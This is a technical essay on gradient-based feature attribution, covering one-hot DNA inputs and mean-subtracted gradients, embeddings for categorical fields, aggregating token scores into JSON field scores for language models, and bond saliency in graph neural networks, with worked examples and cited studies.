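Recent work on explaining tabular foundation models mostly aims to produce Shapley values. The best-known of these models, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table together with an unlabelled row and predicts the missing label without further training. Explaining it with KernelSHAP is slow because every altered record requires another run. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a similar model that computes each class score as a base value plus one contribution per column and is trained to make these contributions match Shapley values. On 14 datasets with few columns, explaining 50 records took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions,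 which are somewhat less accurate than TabPFN's (average ROC-AUC of 0.848 against 0.872, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) adapts TabPFN to estimate Shapley values for another model when only that model's inputs and predictions are available. Models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the paper describes its results as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". Neither method differentiates the class score with respect to the columns. Gradients would be possible in principle, but ShapPFN standardises each input column and clips extreme values, so its derivatives would be per standard deviation and zero for any value beyond the limit.

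## Categories: what a derivative means for the letters of DNA

Categorical columns have no units, so they avoid the main problem with numeric columns. But their values are names, and you can't take a small step from one name to another. DNA is a good test of what a derivative can still measure. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T, so a sequence of 200 letters is like a table row with 200 categorical columns that share the same four values. Biologists know many of the short patterns, called motifs, where proteins attach to DNA and raise or lower gene activity. Experimenters can plant known motifs in random sequences, train a classifier to recognise them and check whether the saliency scores mark the right letters.

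### The four inputs always sum to 1

One-hot encoding gives each position four inputs, so that A is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, C is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and so on. Whatever the letter,

$$x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1$$

The non-negative inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat surface called a simplex, with the four letters at its corners. All training and test sequences lie on this surface. The network also computes scores for inputs off the surface, such as $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ or $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, but there are no data to check those scores against.

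As a result, the predictions do not determine the gradient. A linear model is enough to prove this. Suppose one position contributes to the class score as follows, with $b$ standing for everything else:

$$S = w_A x_A + w_C x_C + w_G x_G + w_T x_T + b$$

Now add a constant $k$ to all four weights and subtract $k$ from $b$:

$$S' = S + k\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The expression in brackets is zero for every valid input, so both models give every possible sequence the same score. But the derivatives of the second model are $w_A + k$, $w_C + k$, $w_G + k$ and $w_T + k$. With $k = 100$ this position would probably rank first by absolute gradient, and with $k = -w_A$ the derivative for A would be zero. Data cannot determine which $k$ is right. Subtracting $k$ from the weights at another position, instead of from $b$, would move saliency from one position to the other without changing any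 prediction.

Statisticians avoid this problem in regression by dropping one category's column, so that each remaining weight measures the difference from the dropped category. A yes/no field stored as a single 0 or 1 works the same way. Networks for DNA normally keep all four columns.

In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, differences in $k$ between positions come from the random starting weights. Each training sequence changes only the weight of the letter present at each position, and by the same amount at every position. The sum of the four weights therefore changes equally everywhere, so the initial differences between positions remain. Deep networks are more complicated, but Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that larger random starting weights also produced larger gradient components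 pointing off the surface.

### Subtracting the mean

Their correction subtracts the mean of the four derivatives at a position from each of them:

$$G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{4}\,(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)$$

The formula comes from splitting the gradient into a part perpendicular to the surface and a part along it. The unit vector $n = \frac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$ is perpendicular to the surface, so the first part is $(G \cdot n)\,n = (\mu, \mu, \mu, \mu)$. Subtracting it leaves the part along the surface. Adding $k$ to all four weights also adds $k$ to $\mu$, so $k$ cancels.

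Take two positions that both hold the letter A:

| | Derivatives for A, C, G, T | Mean | Corrected derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (5.2, 4.8, 5.1, 4.9) | 5.0 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) |
| Position 2 | (2, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | (2, −1, −1, 0) |

If each position's score is its largest absolute derivative, position 1 leads by 5.2 to 2 before the correction and trails by 0.2 to 2 after it. Using the length of the derivative vector instead gives the same order, with scores of 10.0 and 2.4 before and 0.3 and 2.4 after. The large raw derivatives at position 1 are almost equal, so the model's output hardly depends on which letter is there. Majdandzic and colleagues saw the largest corrections in cases like this one, where all the scores at a position had the same sign.

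Gradient times input keeps only the derivative for the letter present, which still contains $k$, so it does not solve the problem. Integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros has the same problem, because its path lies off the surface until it reaches the sequence. A baseline of $1/4$ for every letter is on the surface. With this baseline, the total score of a position that holds A in a linear model is $w_A - \mu$, which equals the corrected derivative.

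### Tests on planted and real motifs

Majdandzic and Koo first tested the correction on synthetic DNA in *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (2021), and the 2023 paper extended the test. Both papers used 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small set, and negative sequences contained motifs from a pool that also included 100 unrelated ones. The researchers trained four convolutional networks, which scan their input for short patterns, from 50 random starting points each. They compared the saliency maps with the planted motifs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional, and two measures of how well the scores separate motif letters from the rest.

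The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the truth. It also improved integrated gradients and two methods that average many gradients. Majdandzic and Koo called the gain "quite modest, though very consistent", while the 2023 paper called it substantial. Both papers plot the gains run by run and give no average in the text.

The correction can raise the cosine similarity at a position by at most 0.09 when the angle between the gradient and the surface is 25°, and by at most 0.5 when the angle is 60°. The table shows how often large angles occurred in the synthetic maps of the 2023 study. For comparison, its third column gives the share expected if each gradient pointed in a random direction in four dimensions.

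| Angle | Positions above this angle | Random direction | Gradient length left at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | about 20–40% | 39% | 87% |
| 45° | about 10–20% | 18% | 71% |
| 60° | about 5–15% | 6% | 50% |

Both papers conclude that the learned functions mostly align with the surface. But random gradients would be about as well aligned, since only one of the four dimensions points off the surface. Gradients at the motifs align somewhat better than chance: Majdandzic and Koo measured a standard deviation of about 25° in their angles, compared with about 33° for random directions. The angles were more widely spread at background positions, so the correction mainly removes false signals between the motifs.

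For real data, Majdandzic and colleagues used ten ChIP-seq datasets, which record where a given protein binds to DNA. Nobody knows the true importance of each letter in these data, so they trained 50 slightly different networks and used the average of their saliency maps instead. Correcting one network's map brought it closer to this average, especially at large angles. This is almost certain to happen if the off-surface components are random, because averaging 50 independent random components shrinks them about sevenfold, and the correction removes them entirely. The result is good evidence that these components vary between training runs, but weaker evidence that the corrected map is biologically right.

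The researchers also examined three kinds of published networks, including DeepSTARR, which was trained on 402,296 sequences to predict how strongly a stretch of DNA boosts gene activity. They found large angles in all of them. The corrected maps usually looked cleaner and rarely worse, though the researchers chose the printed examples for their large angles and clear motifs. They warn that the correction leaves every other source of noise in place.

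### Estimating the effect of a swap

For a category, the natural question is what would happen to the score if another category took its place. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ lowers $x_a$ from 1 to 0 and raises $x_b$ from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change is a difference of two derivatives:

$$S(b) - S(a) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_a}$$

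The constant $k$ cancels here even without the correction. At position 1 in the example, replacing A with C, G or T has estimated effects of −0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. At position 2, the estimated effects of the three replacements are −3, −3 and −2. The corrected derivative for the letter present is three quarters of the average estimated loss from replacing that letter. It is 0.2 at position 1, where the average loss is 0.27, and 2 at position 2, where the average loss is 2.67.

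*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this approximation to attack text classifiers. Its program looks for a few character changes that make a classifier mislabel a news story. One forward and one backward pass estimate how every possible swap would affect the classifier's error, whereas computing the exact effects would require a separate run for each swap. The program makes a promising swap, recomputes the derivatives and repeats, keeping several candidate texts as it goes. By changing up to 10 per cent of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the stories, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was at least 90 per cent confident in the wrong label.

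So the derivatives are good enough to find harmful swaps among thousands of candidates. This is easier than estimating the effect of each swap correctly, because an attacker needs only a few harmful swaps, whereas explaining a prediction requires a reasonable estimate for every position.

The estimate is exact when the score is linear in the inputs, but a swap is a step of fixed size and cannot be made smaller. It goes wrong when the slope changes between the two letters. Suppose a network recognises the motif ACG by counting how many of the three letters match:

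$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{matches} - 2.5)$$

The full motif, ACG, scores 1, and anything less scores 0. For ACG, the derivative at the first position is 2 for A and 0 for the other letters, so the estimated effect of replacing the A is −2, twice the true effect of −1. For ACT, every derivative is 0, so the estimated effect of changing T to G is also 0, although this change completes the motif and raises the score to 1. Derivatives can therefore exaggerate the effect of replacing a letter in an existing motif and miss a mutation that would create one.

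Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing a single character can be a large step for a real network too. When they changed "local" to "loral", the new string's internal representation was closest to that of "moral", and "local" was not among the five closest words. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to P moved the prediction from World at 57 per cent to Sci/Tech at 95 per cent.

Subtracting the mean cannot repair such errors. Real sequences occupy only the corners of the surface, although Majdandzic and colleagues describe the part of the gradient along the surface as the part that data support. Adding the term $c\,x_A(1 - x_A)$ to the class score changes no prediction, since $x_A$ is always 0 or 1, but it changes the derivative for A by $-c$ where the letter is A and by $c$ where it is not. Three quarters of this change remains after the correction. The predictions therefore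 determine the corrected gradient only if the model is known to be linear. For other models, the corrected gradient's accuracy depends on how smoothly the network behaves between letters. Training on blends of two sequences, called mixup, might help. A blend of two one-hot vectors still sums to 1, so mixup would mainly constrain the network between the corners, rather than off the surface as the 2023 paper suggests.

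The alternative is to replace each letter in turn with every other letter and run the network again each time. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology*, a 2024 review, calls this in silico saturation mutagenesis. It needs no correction, because every input is a valid sequence. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 single swaps, which a computer can handle easily for one sequence but less easily for a million. A sensible compromise is to rank the swaps by derivative and run only the top few, though this could still miss a swap like the one that completes the motif.

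### Letters that never occur at a position

So far, every letter could occur at every position. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, point out that experiments often restrict which letters can occur at a given position. Their example is a set of 30,483 nine-letter RNA sequences from a study of how cells cut and join RNA. Position 4 is always G, and position 5 is always C or U, which RNA uses where DNA has T.

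Suppose a model includes the term $\theta x_A$ at position 4. Since $x_A$ is zero there in every sequence, the term never affects a prediction, whatever the value of $\theta$. But the corrected gradient, in the order A, C, G, U, is

$$\theta \left(\tfrac{3}{4},\ -\tfrac{1}{4},\ -\tfrac{1}{4},\ -\tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

The data don't constrain $\theta$, so they don't constrain these four scores either. The correction removes the direction in which all four inputs rise together but keeps the direction from G to A, which runs along the surface.

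The effect is worse for gradient times input. Before the correction, the term contributes zero to the derivative for G, the only letter that ever appears. After the correction, it contributes $-\theta/4$, because the mean includes the meaningless derivative for A. So at a position with unobserved letters, the correction can add noise to the score of the letter present. This is an algebraic argument, and Khodagholi and Yousefi did not measure how large the effect is in trained networks. Its size depends partly on whether training penalizes large weights. The data never change a weight whose input is always zero, so it keeps its random starting value unless such a penalty shrinks it.

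Running the network on altered sequences doesn't help either. Changing G to A at position 4 changes the score by exactly $\theta$, which is correct for this model but has no basis in the data. The safest remedy is to compare only letters that occurred in training. At position 5 this means subtracting the mean of the C and U derivatives alone. At position 4 the letter never varied, so there is nothing to compare, and a score of zero would mislead a user who didn't know that.

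| Score | Constant $k$ added to all weights | Behaviour between letters | Letter never observed | Cost for 200 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw derivative | Changes | Affects it | Arbitrary for that letter | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Derivative minus the mean of four | No effect | Affects it | Arbitrary for all four letters | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Difference of two derivatives | No effect | Affects it | Arbitrary for swaps to that letter | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
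| Swap and run again | No effect | No effect | Arbitrary for swaps to that letter | 601 forward passes |

Ordinary tables have a similar problem when every category occurs but some combinations do not. Suppose a table has columns for country and city. Adding $k$ to a model's weight for France and subtracting $k$ from its weight for every French city leaves the score of every real record unchanged, because France and French cities always appear together. The derivatives in both columns change, though, and subtracting the mean within each column does not undo this. Any statement about how much the country matters apart from the city would depend on records that don't exist, such as one pairing Paris with Germany.

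### Are gradients undefined for categories?

In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) state that gradient attribution is "undefined for categorical inputs". They train a transformer on medical tables. It turns each field into a vector and combines the vectors into a short list of numbers $z$ that summarises the patient. A decision tree finds rules on $z$, such as $z_5 > 0.44$, and an attribution step then identifies the original fields behind each rule. This step scores a numeric field by the absolute derivative of $z_j$ with respect to the field, multiplied by the field's absolute value. For categorical fields it uses attention weights, which determine how much each field's vector contributes when the transformer mixes the vectors.

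Their statement is true of the integers that represent categories in their input file. Their program uses each integer to look up a learned embedding. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 stand for three types of chest pain. The lookup table has no row 2.1, so there is no derivative with respect to the code. Treating the code as an ordinary number would not help, because the order of the codes is arbitrary.

But the lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings, and that operation has a derivative. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current category and $e_b$ that of another, the estimated effect of the swap is

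$$z_j(b) - z_j(a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial e}$$

For example, if the derivatives with respect to the embedding are $(2, -1)$ and the two embeddings are $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.6)$, the difference between them is $(-0.3, 0.5)$ and the estimate is −1.1. The backward pass that Lotfian Delouee and colleagues already run for the numeric fields can also supply these derivatives, so gradients are defined for categories in their network. The difficulty is that the estimate covers a jump from one embedding to another, so its accuracy depends on how the network behaves between them.

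Attention weights avoid that difficulty because they measure how the transformer mixes the fields, not how $z$ would change if a field had a different value. A field can get a large weight even if all its categories have nearly the same embedding and swapping them would barely change $z$. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues accept that attention is not a sufficient explanation, so they average it with the gradient scores. But their method gives categorical fields no gradient score, so attention is the only evidence for these fields. The averaging may also favour numeric fields. Each set of scores sums to 1 before averaging, so if a missing gradient score counts as zero, the numeric fields together always receive at least half of the total importance.

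Their results don't settle whether attention picks the right categorical fields. The five top-ranked fields go into a small decision tree, and the resulting rules beat rules learned directly from the original columns on five of six datasets, by 0.04 to 0.23 in AUROC. This comparison tests the whole pipeline, so it doesn't isolate the choice of fields. They also checked that the ranking of fields stayed stable across four sizes of $z$, with blood glucose always first, but they used the Pima diabetes data, where all eight fields are numeric.

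The program also reserves an "unknown" category for values that appear only after training. No training record uses it, so its embedding stays close to its random starting values, and a swap to "unknown" is as arbitrary as a swap from G to A at position 4. For the observed categories, there is little need to approximate, because a field with five categories needs only four extra runs per patient to find the exact change in $z$.

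## A record written as text: from token scores to field scores

A language model needs no separate encoding for each column, because it reads the whole record as text. Take this JSON record of a device, and a model that has to decide whether the device is a loudspeaker:

```
{"port": 1400, "vendor": "Sonos, Inc."}
```

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in where they cut. One plausible result, leaving out spaces, has 16 tokens:

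```
{"   port   ":   140   0   ,   "   vendor   ":   "   Son   os   ,   Inc   ."   }
```

The token boundaries don't match the JSON's structure. The port number is split into two tokens, and the token `."` contains both the period that ends the vendor's name and the closing quotation mark.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token. In the usual version of BERT, an early transformer language model, an embedding has 768 numbers, so one backward pass gives 16 × 768 = 12,288 derivatives for this record. As with any category, these describe the effect of small changes to the embedding, not of changes to the token itself. To get the two field scores, we first reduce each token's 768 derivatives to one score, then combine the scores of the tokens in each field.

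A model that answers in words also needs a substitute for the class score. *ABLE* (2026), which uses attributions to compare language models with one another, takes the log-probability of each answer option. This depends on the rival answers too, as any probability does. For two answers of one token each, taking the difference removes the influence of all other words, because the normalising term cancels:

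$$\log P_{\text{yes}} - \log P_{\text{no}} = S_{\text{yes}} - S_{\text{no}}$$

### Four reductions of the same vectors

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and two of the tokens had these invented gradients and embeddings:

| | `140` | `Son` | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 4, 0) | (2, −2, 1) | |
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.1, 1) | (1, −0.5, 0) | |
| Signed sum of the gradient | 4 | 1 | `140` |
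| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 4 | 5 | `Son` |
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | 4 | 3 | `140` |
| Product with the embedding | 0.4 | 3 | `Son` |

The gradient's length is the slope in the steepest direction, per unit of distance the embedding moves. The sum of absolute values is the largest first-order change when each number in the embedding can move by up to one unit. The signed sum is the slope when all the numbers rise together, which is a direction of no particular interest. It also lets large derivatives cancel, so a gradient of (5, −5, 0) gets a score of zero. The product is the text version of gradient times input. It estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, which is the same as removing the token only if an all-zero embedding means "no token".

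One argument favors the length over the sum of absolute values. The individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning of their own, so one could rotate all the embeddings, let the next layer undo the rotation, and get exactly the same predictions. Rotation preserves lengths and products, but it can change the sum of absolute values. One such rotation turns the gradient of `Son` into (3, 0, 0), which lowers its sum from 5 to 3, while the sum for `140` can't fall below its length of 4, so the ranking reverses even though the predictions stay the same.

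In practice these two reductions usually give nearly proportional scores, because each vector has many entries. If the 768 derivatives scatter like normally distributed random numbers, the sum of their absolute values is always about 22 times the vector's Euclidean length.

Researchers have not settled on one reduction. Hechtlinger used the length. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the sum of absolute values, and *ABLE* uses the product, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the sum of absolute values for the plain gradient but the length for gradient times input. The documentation for *simple_gradient*, a function in the language-model library AllenNLP, describes the gradients as "normalized and sanitized" but doesn't name the reduction.

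### Planted shortcuts in older models

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice matters by planting clues in text. The models it tested, BERT and an LSTM (a network that reads a text one token after another), are now dated, but few later experiments have had such a clear right answer.

The researchers used three collections of English texts with two classes each: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts and inserted invented tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the "token in context" version, that token did so only if a second special token was also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the same two tokens appeared in both classes and their order determined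 the label. The altered copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token versions, the researchers also put single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one such token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

The trained models correctly classified at least 99.7 per cent of new texts with planted clues. Models trained on the original data got 50 per cent of the same texts right, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the label, and a good attribution method should rank them first. The table gives the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top one or two places, averaged here over the three collections.

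| Method | BERT: one token / in context / ordered pair | LSTM: one token / in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 / 95 / 99 | 77 / 51 / 53 |
| Signed mean of the gradient | 41 / 42 / 42 | 37 / 33 / 36 |
| Gradient times embedding | 43 / 45 / 43 | 100 / 60 / 87 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 80 / 57 / 60 | 100 / 76 / 76 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 99 / 75 / 75 | 100 / 78 / 77 |

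The first two rows use the same derivatives, so for BERT the reduction alone makes the difference between 99 and 41 per cent. The signed mean ranks tokens exactly as the signed sum does. One likely reason for the gap is that positive and negative derivatives cancel. Another is that a decisive token whose derivatives add up to a large negative number drops to the bottom of the list. In the toxic comments with one planted token, BERT's ranking by length put that token first, while its ranking by signed mean put it 48th on average. The sum of absolute values did as well as the length.

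The LSTM results suggest that this may not hold for other networks. With the LSTM, the product with the embedding found every single planted token, while the length found only 37 per cent in the toxic comments. With two planted tokens, the length scored close to 50 per cent, as it would if it usually found one of the two. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which pass each layer's input on unchanged alongside the processed version.

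For gradients and products, it made almost no difference whether the researchers differentiated the class score or the probability. With two classes this follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial e_i} = P(1-P)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The factor $P(1-P)$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their ranking. It did change integrated gradients, because it varies along the path from the baseline. The baseline also mattered. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than the plain product.

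Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, and the clues they planted were the only parts of a text that predicted its label. A real record often contains several clues to the same answer. A model that has seen many Sonos devices could recognise this one from the port or the vendor, so the gradient for either could be small, for the reasons given for flat regions in numeric columns.

### Tests on models that generate text

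Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test on newer models in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* They gave six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families prompts with 10, 50 or 100 solved examples and one question to answer. In five of the six tasks, all the examples but one fitted two rules. For instance, "aa becomes aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, and only "vvv becomes vvvvv" shows that adding is right. An attribution method passed if it ranked this decisive example among the top two. The sixth task only required looking up a value given earlier in the prompt.

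Removing the examples one at a time and rerunning the model worked best overall. Among the gradient methods, the sum of absolute values usually came first, and integrated gradients came last on all six tasks. Three of the tasks were hard for every method. Gradient scores tended to get worse as the models got larger.

Even removal often failed with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, ranking the decisive example first in only 50 to 56 per cent of cases on four of the tasks. The model was biased towards one rule and still chose it without the decisive example, in one task 98 per cent of the time. When that rule was correct, removing the example therefore changed nothing, even though the example logically settles the question.

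All methods did worse when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do. On one task, with 10 examples, the sum of absolute values put the decisive example in the top two in 38 per cent of cases. Removal did so in 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Removal gave 82 per cent of the total score to the written reasoning, which comes between the examples and the answer.

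Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use plain gradients as a baseline for a new method. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its method with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, and reports the highest scores for its own on three datasets. In some such comparisons, a token's attribution score sets the probability that the token stays in the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) objects that where the output curves, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change in the input, which is large when a token is masked.

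So the evidence favours the length or the sum of absolute values for transformers, though only weakly for large ones. It covers only models whose weights are available, since computing a gradient requires them.

### Combining tokens into a field

Few published studies test this second step on JSON. The claims below come from reasoning about how the models work, unless a study is cited.

Suppose the two tokens of `1400` have gradient lengths of 0.9 and 0.3, and the five tokens that make up `Sonos, Inc.` have lengths of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. There are several ways to get a field score from these. Each gives the largest first-order change in the class score for a different amount of permitted movement:

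| Rule | Port | Vendor | Permitted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.5 | Every embedding in the field moves by 1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | Every embedding moves by 1 divided by the number of tokens |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 | Only one embedding moves, by 1 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 0.95 | 0.74 | The squared distances add up to 1 |

The sum ranks the vendor first, while the other methods rank the port first. Summing favours long strings because it lets every token move, so more tokens allow more total movement. A description of 100 tokens, each with a gradient length of 0.02, would score 2.0 and rank above both fields, although none of its tokens matters much.

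The mean has the opposite fault, because it dilutes a decisive token in a long field. If a log message has one token at 0.9 and 99 others at 0.01, its mean is 0.019. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found this kind of dilution in a related problem, tracing a model's output back to documents in its training data, where averaging over a whole document hid the relevant tokens. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30 with the usual training loss and to 1.00 with a different one.

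The maximum leaves out joint effects. It gives a serial number of eight tokens, each scoring 0.5, the same score as a field with one such token, although changing the whole number could have eight times the effect. The root of the sum of squares gives the serial number 1.41. This score is the length of the vector of all the field's derivatives, so it naturally extends the token-level length, and it grows more slowly with the number of tokens than the sum does.

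Signed products, by contrast, can be summed across tokens, because first-order effects add up. The estimated effect of replacing a whole value with another that has the same number of tokens is the sum of the swap estimates for its tokens, each calculated as for a category with an embedding. There is no such estimate for a replacement with more or fewer tokens, because it also shifts the position of everything after it.

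Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a tool that sums token scores over words, lines or any segments the user defines with a search pattern. Those segments could be JSON fields. They note that long segments may look too important, but report that this was not a major problem in a few cases of their own. Ye and colleagues got similar results with the sum, the maximum and a version that pools the embeddings first. But most of their tasks used a fixed template, so the segments within a prompt were about equally long, whereas JSON values can differ in length by a factor of a hundred. If the sum and the maximum give different top fields, the lengths of the values are the first thing to check.

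### Keys, punctuation, numbers and order

All 16 tokens in the record get scores, but only seven belong to the two values. One option is to drop the other nine. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does something similar for ordinary questions, leaving prompt-structure markers and general formatting symbols out of its attributions. A fixed list of symbols to skip is risky in JSON because it could remove the decimal point from 412.5, the minus sign from −3, or all of an empty list, which consists only of brackets. A parser can instead record which characters belong to each value and match them to tokens, though this still requires a rule for tokens like `."` that contain both part of a value and JSON syntax.

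Keys should have their own scores. The number 1400 means one thing after `port` and another after `price`, so a large derivative for `port` may be reasonable. *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2020), whose program writes records as text with special markers before each name and value, found that leaving out the names tended to help only when they carried no information, such as "attr1", or when there was just one column. Keys and values can also share credit in unexpected ways. Hechtlinger's film review classifier gave its highest score in one review to "ape" in the phrase "ape was outstanding", probably because it processed three words at a time. Adding the key's score to the field's score and also reporting it separately would allow for both possibilities.

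Once a number is split into tokens, it no longer has a derivative per unit. If 1400 is split into `140` and `0`, going to 1401 changes only the second token, while going to 1399 may change both, so two changes of equal size can alter the model's input quite differently. The token scores don't reflect place value either. JSON also allows the same number to be written as 1.4e3, which has different tokens and therefore different scores. To learn how the answer depends on the port, the user has to run the model with other port numbers.

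The order of keys has no meaning in JSON, but it can affect the scores. In a model that reads from left to right, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the vendor comes first, the model can use `Sonos` to interpret 1400, which it can't do in the order shown above. Ye and colleagues found that the accuracy of every method varied with the position of the decisive example, in different ways for different tasks. They connect this with the known tendency of language models to favour information at the beginning or end of the input. They did not test the effect of reordering JSON keys. Writing the keys in the order used in training avoids unfamiliar inputs, and scoring the record in several orders shows how much the ranking depends on key order.

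### Studies of models that read records

Language models do receive records in this form. *Cost-Efficient Prompt Engineering for Unsupervised Entity Resolution* (2023), for example, writes pairs of product records as JSON and asks a model whether they describe the same product. Gradient attribution for such models is rare in the literature. The nearest example is *Nebula*, a malware detector by Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023), who trained a transformer on JSON reports of what programs did in a test environment. They computed integrated gradients with an empty JSON file as the baseline, which gave a score for each token, not for each field. The high-scoring tokens fitted what experts know about the malware families, which makes the scores plausible but doesn't test them against a known answer. Data preparation also replaces every IP address with a placeholder for its type, so a high score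 can show that a public address mattered but not which one.

*LEMON* (2021), a paper on matching records, argues that gradients can't explain why two records do not match, because the model's output is flat for such pairs. If only the probability is flat, the class score may still have a slope. But two records often fail to match because of something neither contains, such as a shared model number, and scoring the existing tokens can't reveal that. *LEMON* therefore inserts tokens from one record into the other and checks whether the match improves.

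Other studies of record matching use different scores or score whole fields. Paganelli, Del Buono and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing How BERT Performs Entity Matching*, group tokens' attention weights by attribute, using both the mean and the maximum. *Dual-Objective Fine-Tuning of BERT for Entity Matching* groups LIME's word weights by type of word, such as model names and product attributes. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *CERTEM*, score each attribute directly and also look for values that would reverse the decision.

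Scoring whole fields by altering them avoids both the reduction and the grouping rule. Deleting one field at a time from the device record takes only two extra runs. The text remains valid JSON if the program removes the key and the comma along with the value. The result is still hard to interpret if the model has never seen a device without a port.

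## Molecules and other graphs: the derivative of a connection

In the records so far, all the information was in the values. A molecule also carries information in its connections, because the same atoms can form different substances depending on how they bond. Its natural representation is a graph, with the atoms as nodes and the bonds as edges.

### How a graph neural network reads a molecule

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers, or vector, for each atom, such as a one-hot encoding of its element. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes each layer as three operations. The network computes a message from each atom to each of its neighbours, aggregates the messages that arrive at each atom, for example by adding them, and combines the result with the atom's own vector to get a new one. After two layers, an atom's vector depends on everything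 up to two bonds away. To classify a single atom, the network computes class scores from that atom's final vector. To classify a whole molecule, it first merges the vectors of all the atoms into one.

The network has two inputs. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom, and the adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of bonded atoms and a 0 for every other pair. For the carbon, oxygen and nitrogen atoms of formamide, in that order and without the hydrogens,

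$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To score the atoms, saliency differentiates the class score with respect to $X$ and reduces each row of derivatives to one number. The element columns are categories, so they have the same problems as DNA letters. The connections add another problem. For a GNN without activation functions, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) writes the derivative for a node's features as a sum over all the paths along which its messages reach the output. An atom with many such paths can therefore get a high score because of its position, whatever its element.

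Bond saliency is computed from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to the entries of $A$. Each bond fills two entries, one per direction, so it has two derivatives. The zeros in $A$ also have derivatives, which estimate the effect of adding a bond with a small weight between unconnected atoms, but the methods below score only existing edges.

### A weaker bond and a missing bond

The derivative for a bond describes a change from 1 to slightly less than 1. The question is usually what happens when the bond is gone, which is a change from 1 to 0. He and colleagues call a score based on this larger change occlusion:

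$$\text{Occ}(i,j) = S(G) - S(G \text{ without edge } (i,j))$$

The two scores can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose each atom of formamide has a single invented feature: 1 for carbon, 1 for oxygen and 1.5 for nitrogen. The first layer adds the neighbours' values to each atom's own value. The second layer computes the class score as 5 times the carbon's new value minus 2 times the sum of its neighbours' new values. If $a$ is the weight of the carbon–oxygen bond and $b$ that of the carbon–nitrogen bond, then

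$$S = 5(1 + a + 1.5b) - 2\big[a(1 + a) + b(1.5 + b)\big] = 5 + 3a - 2a^2 + 4.5b - 2b^2$$

With both bonds present, $a = b = 1$ and the score is 8.5.

| Bond | Derivative | Score without the bond | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–oxygen | −1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

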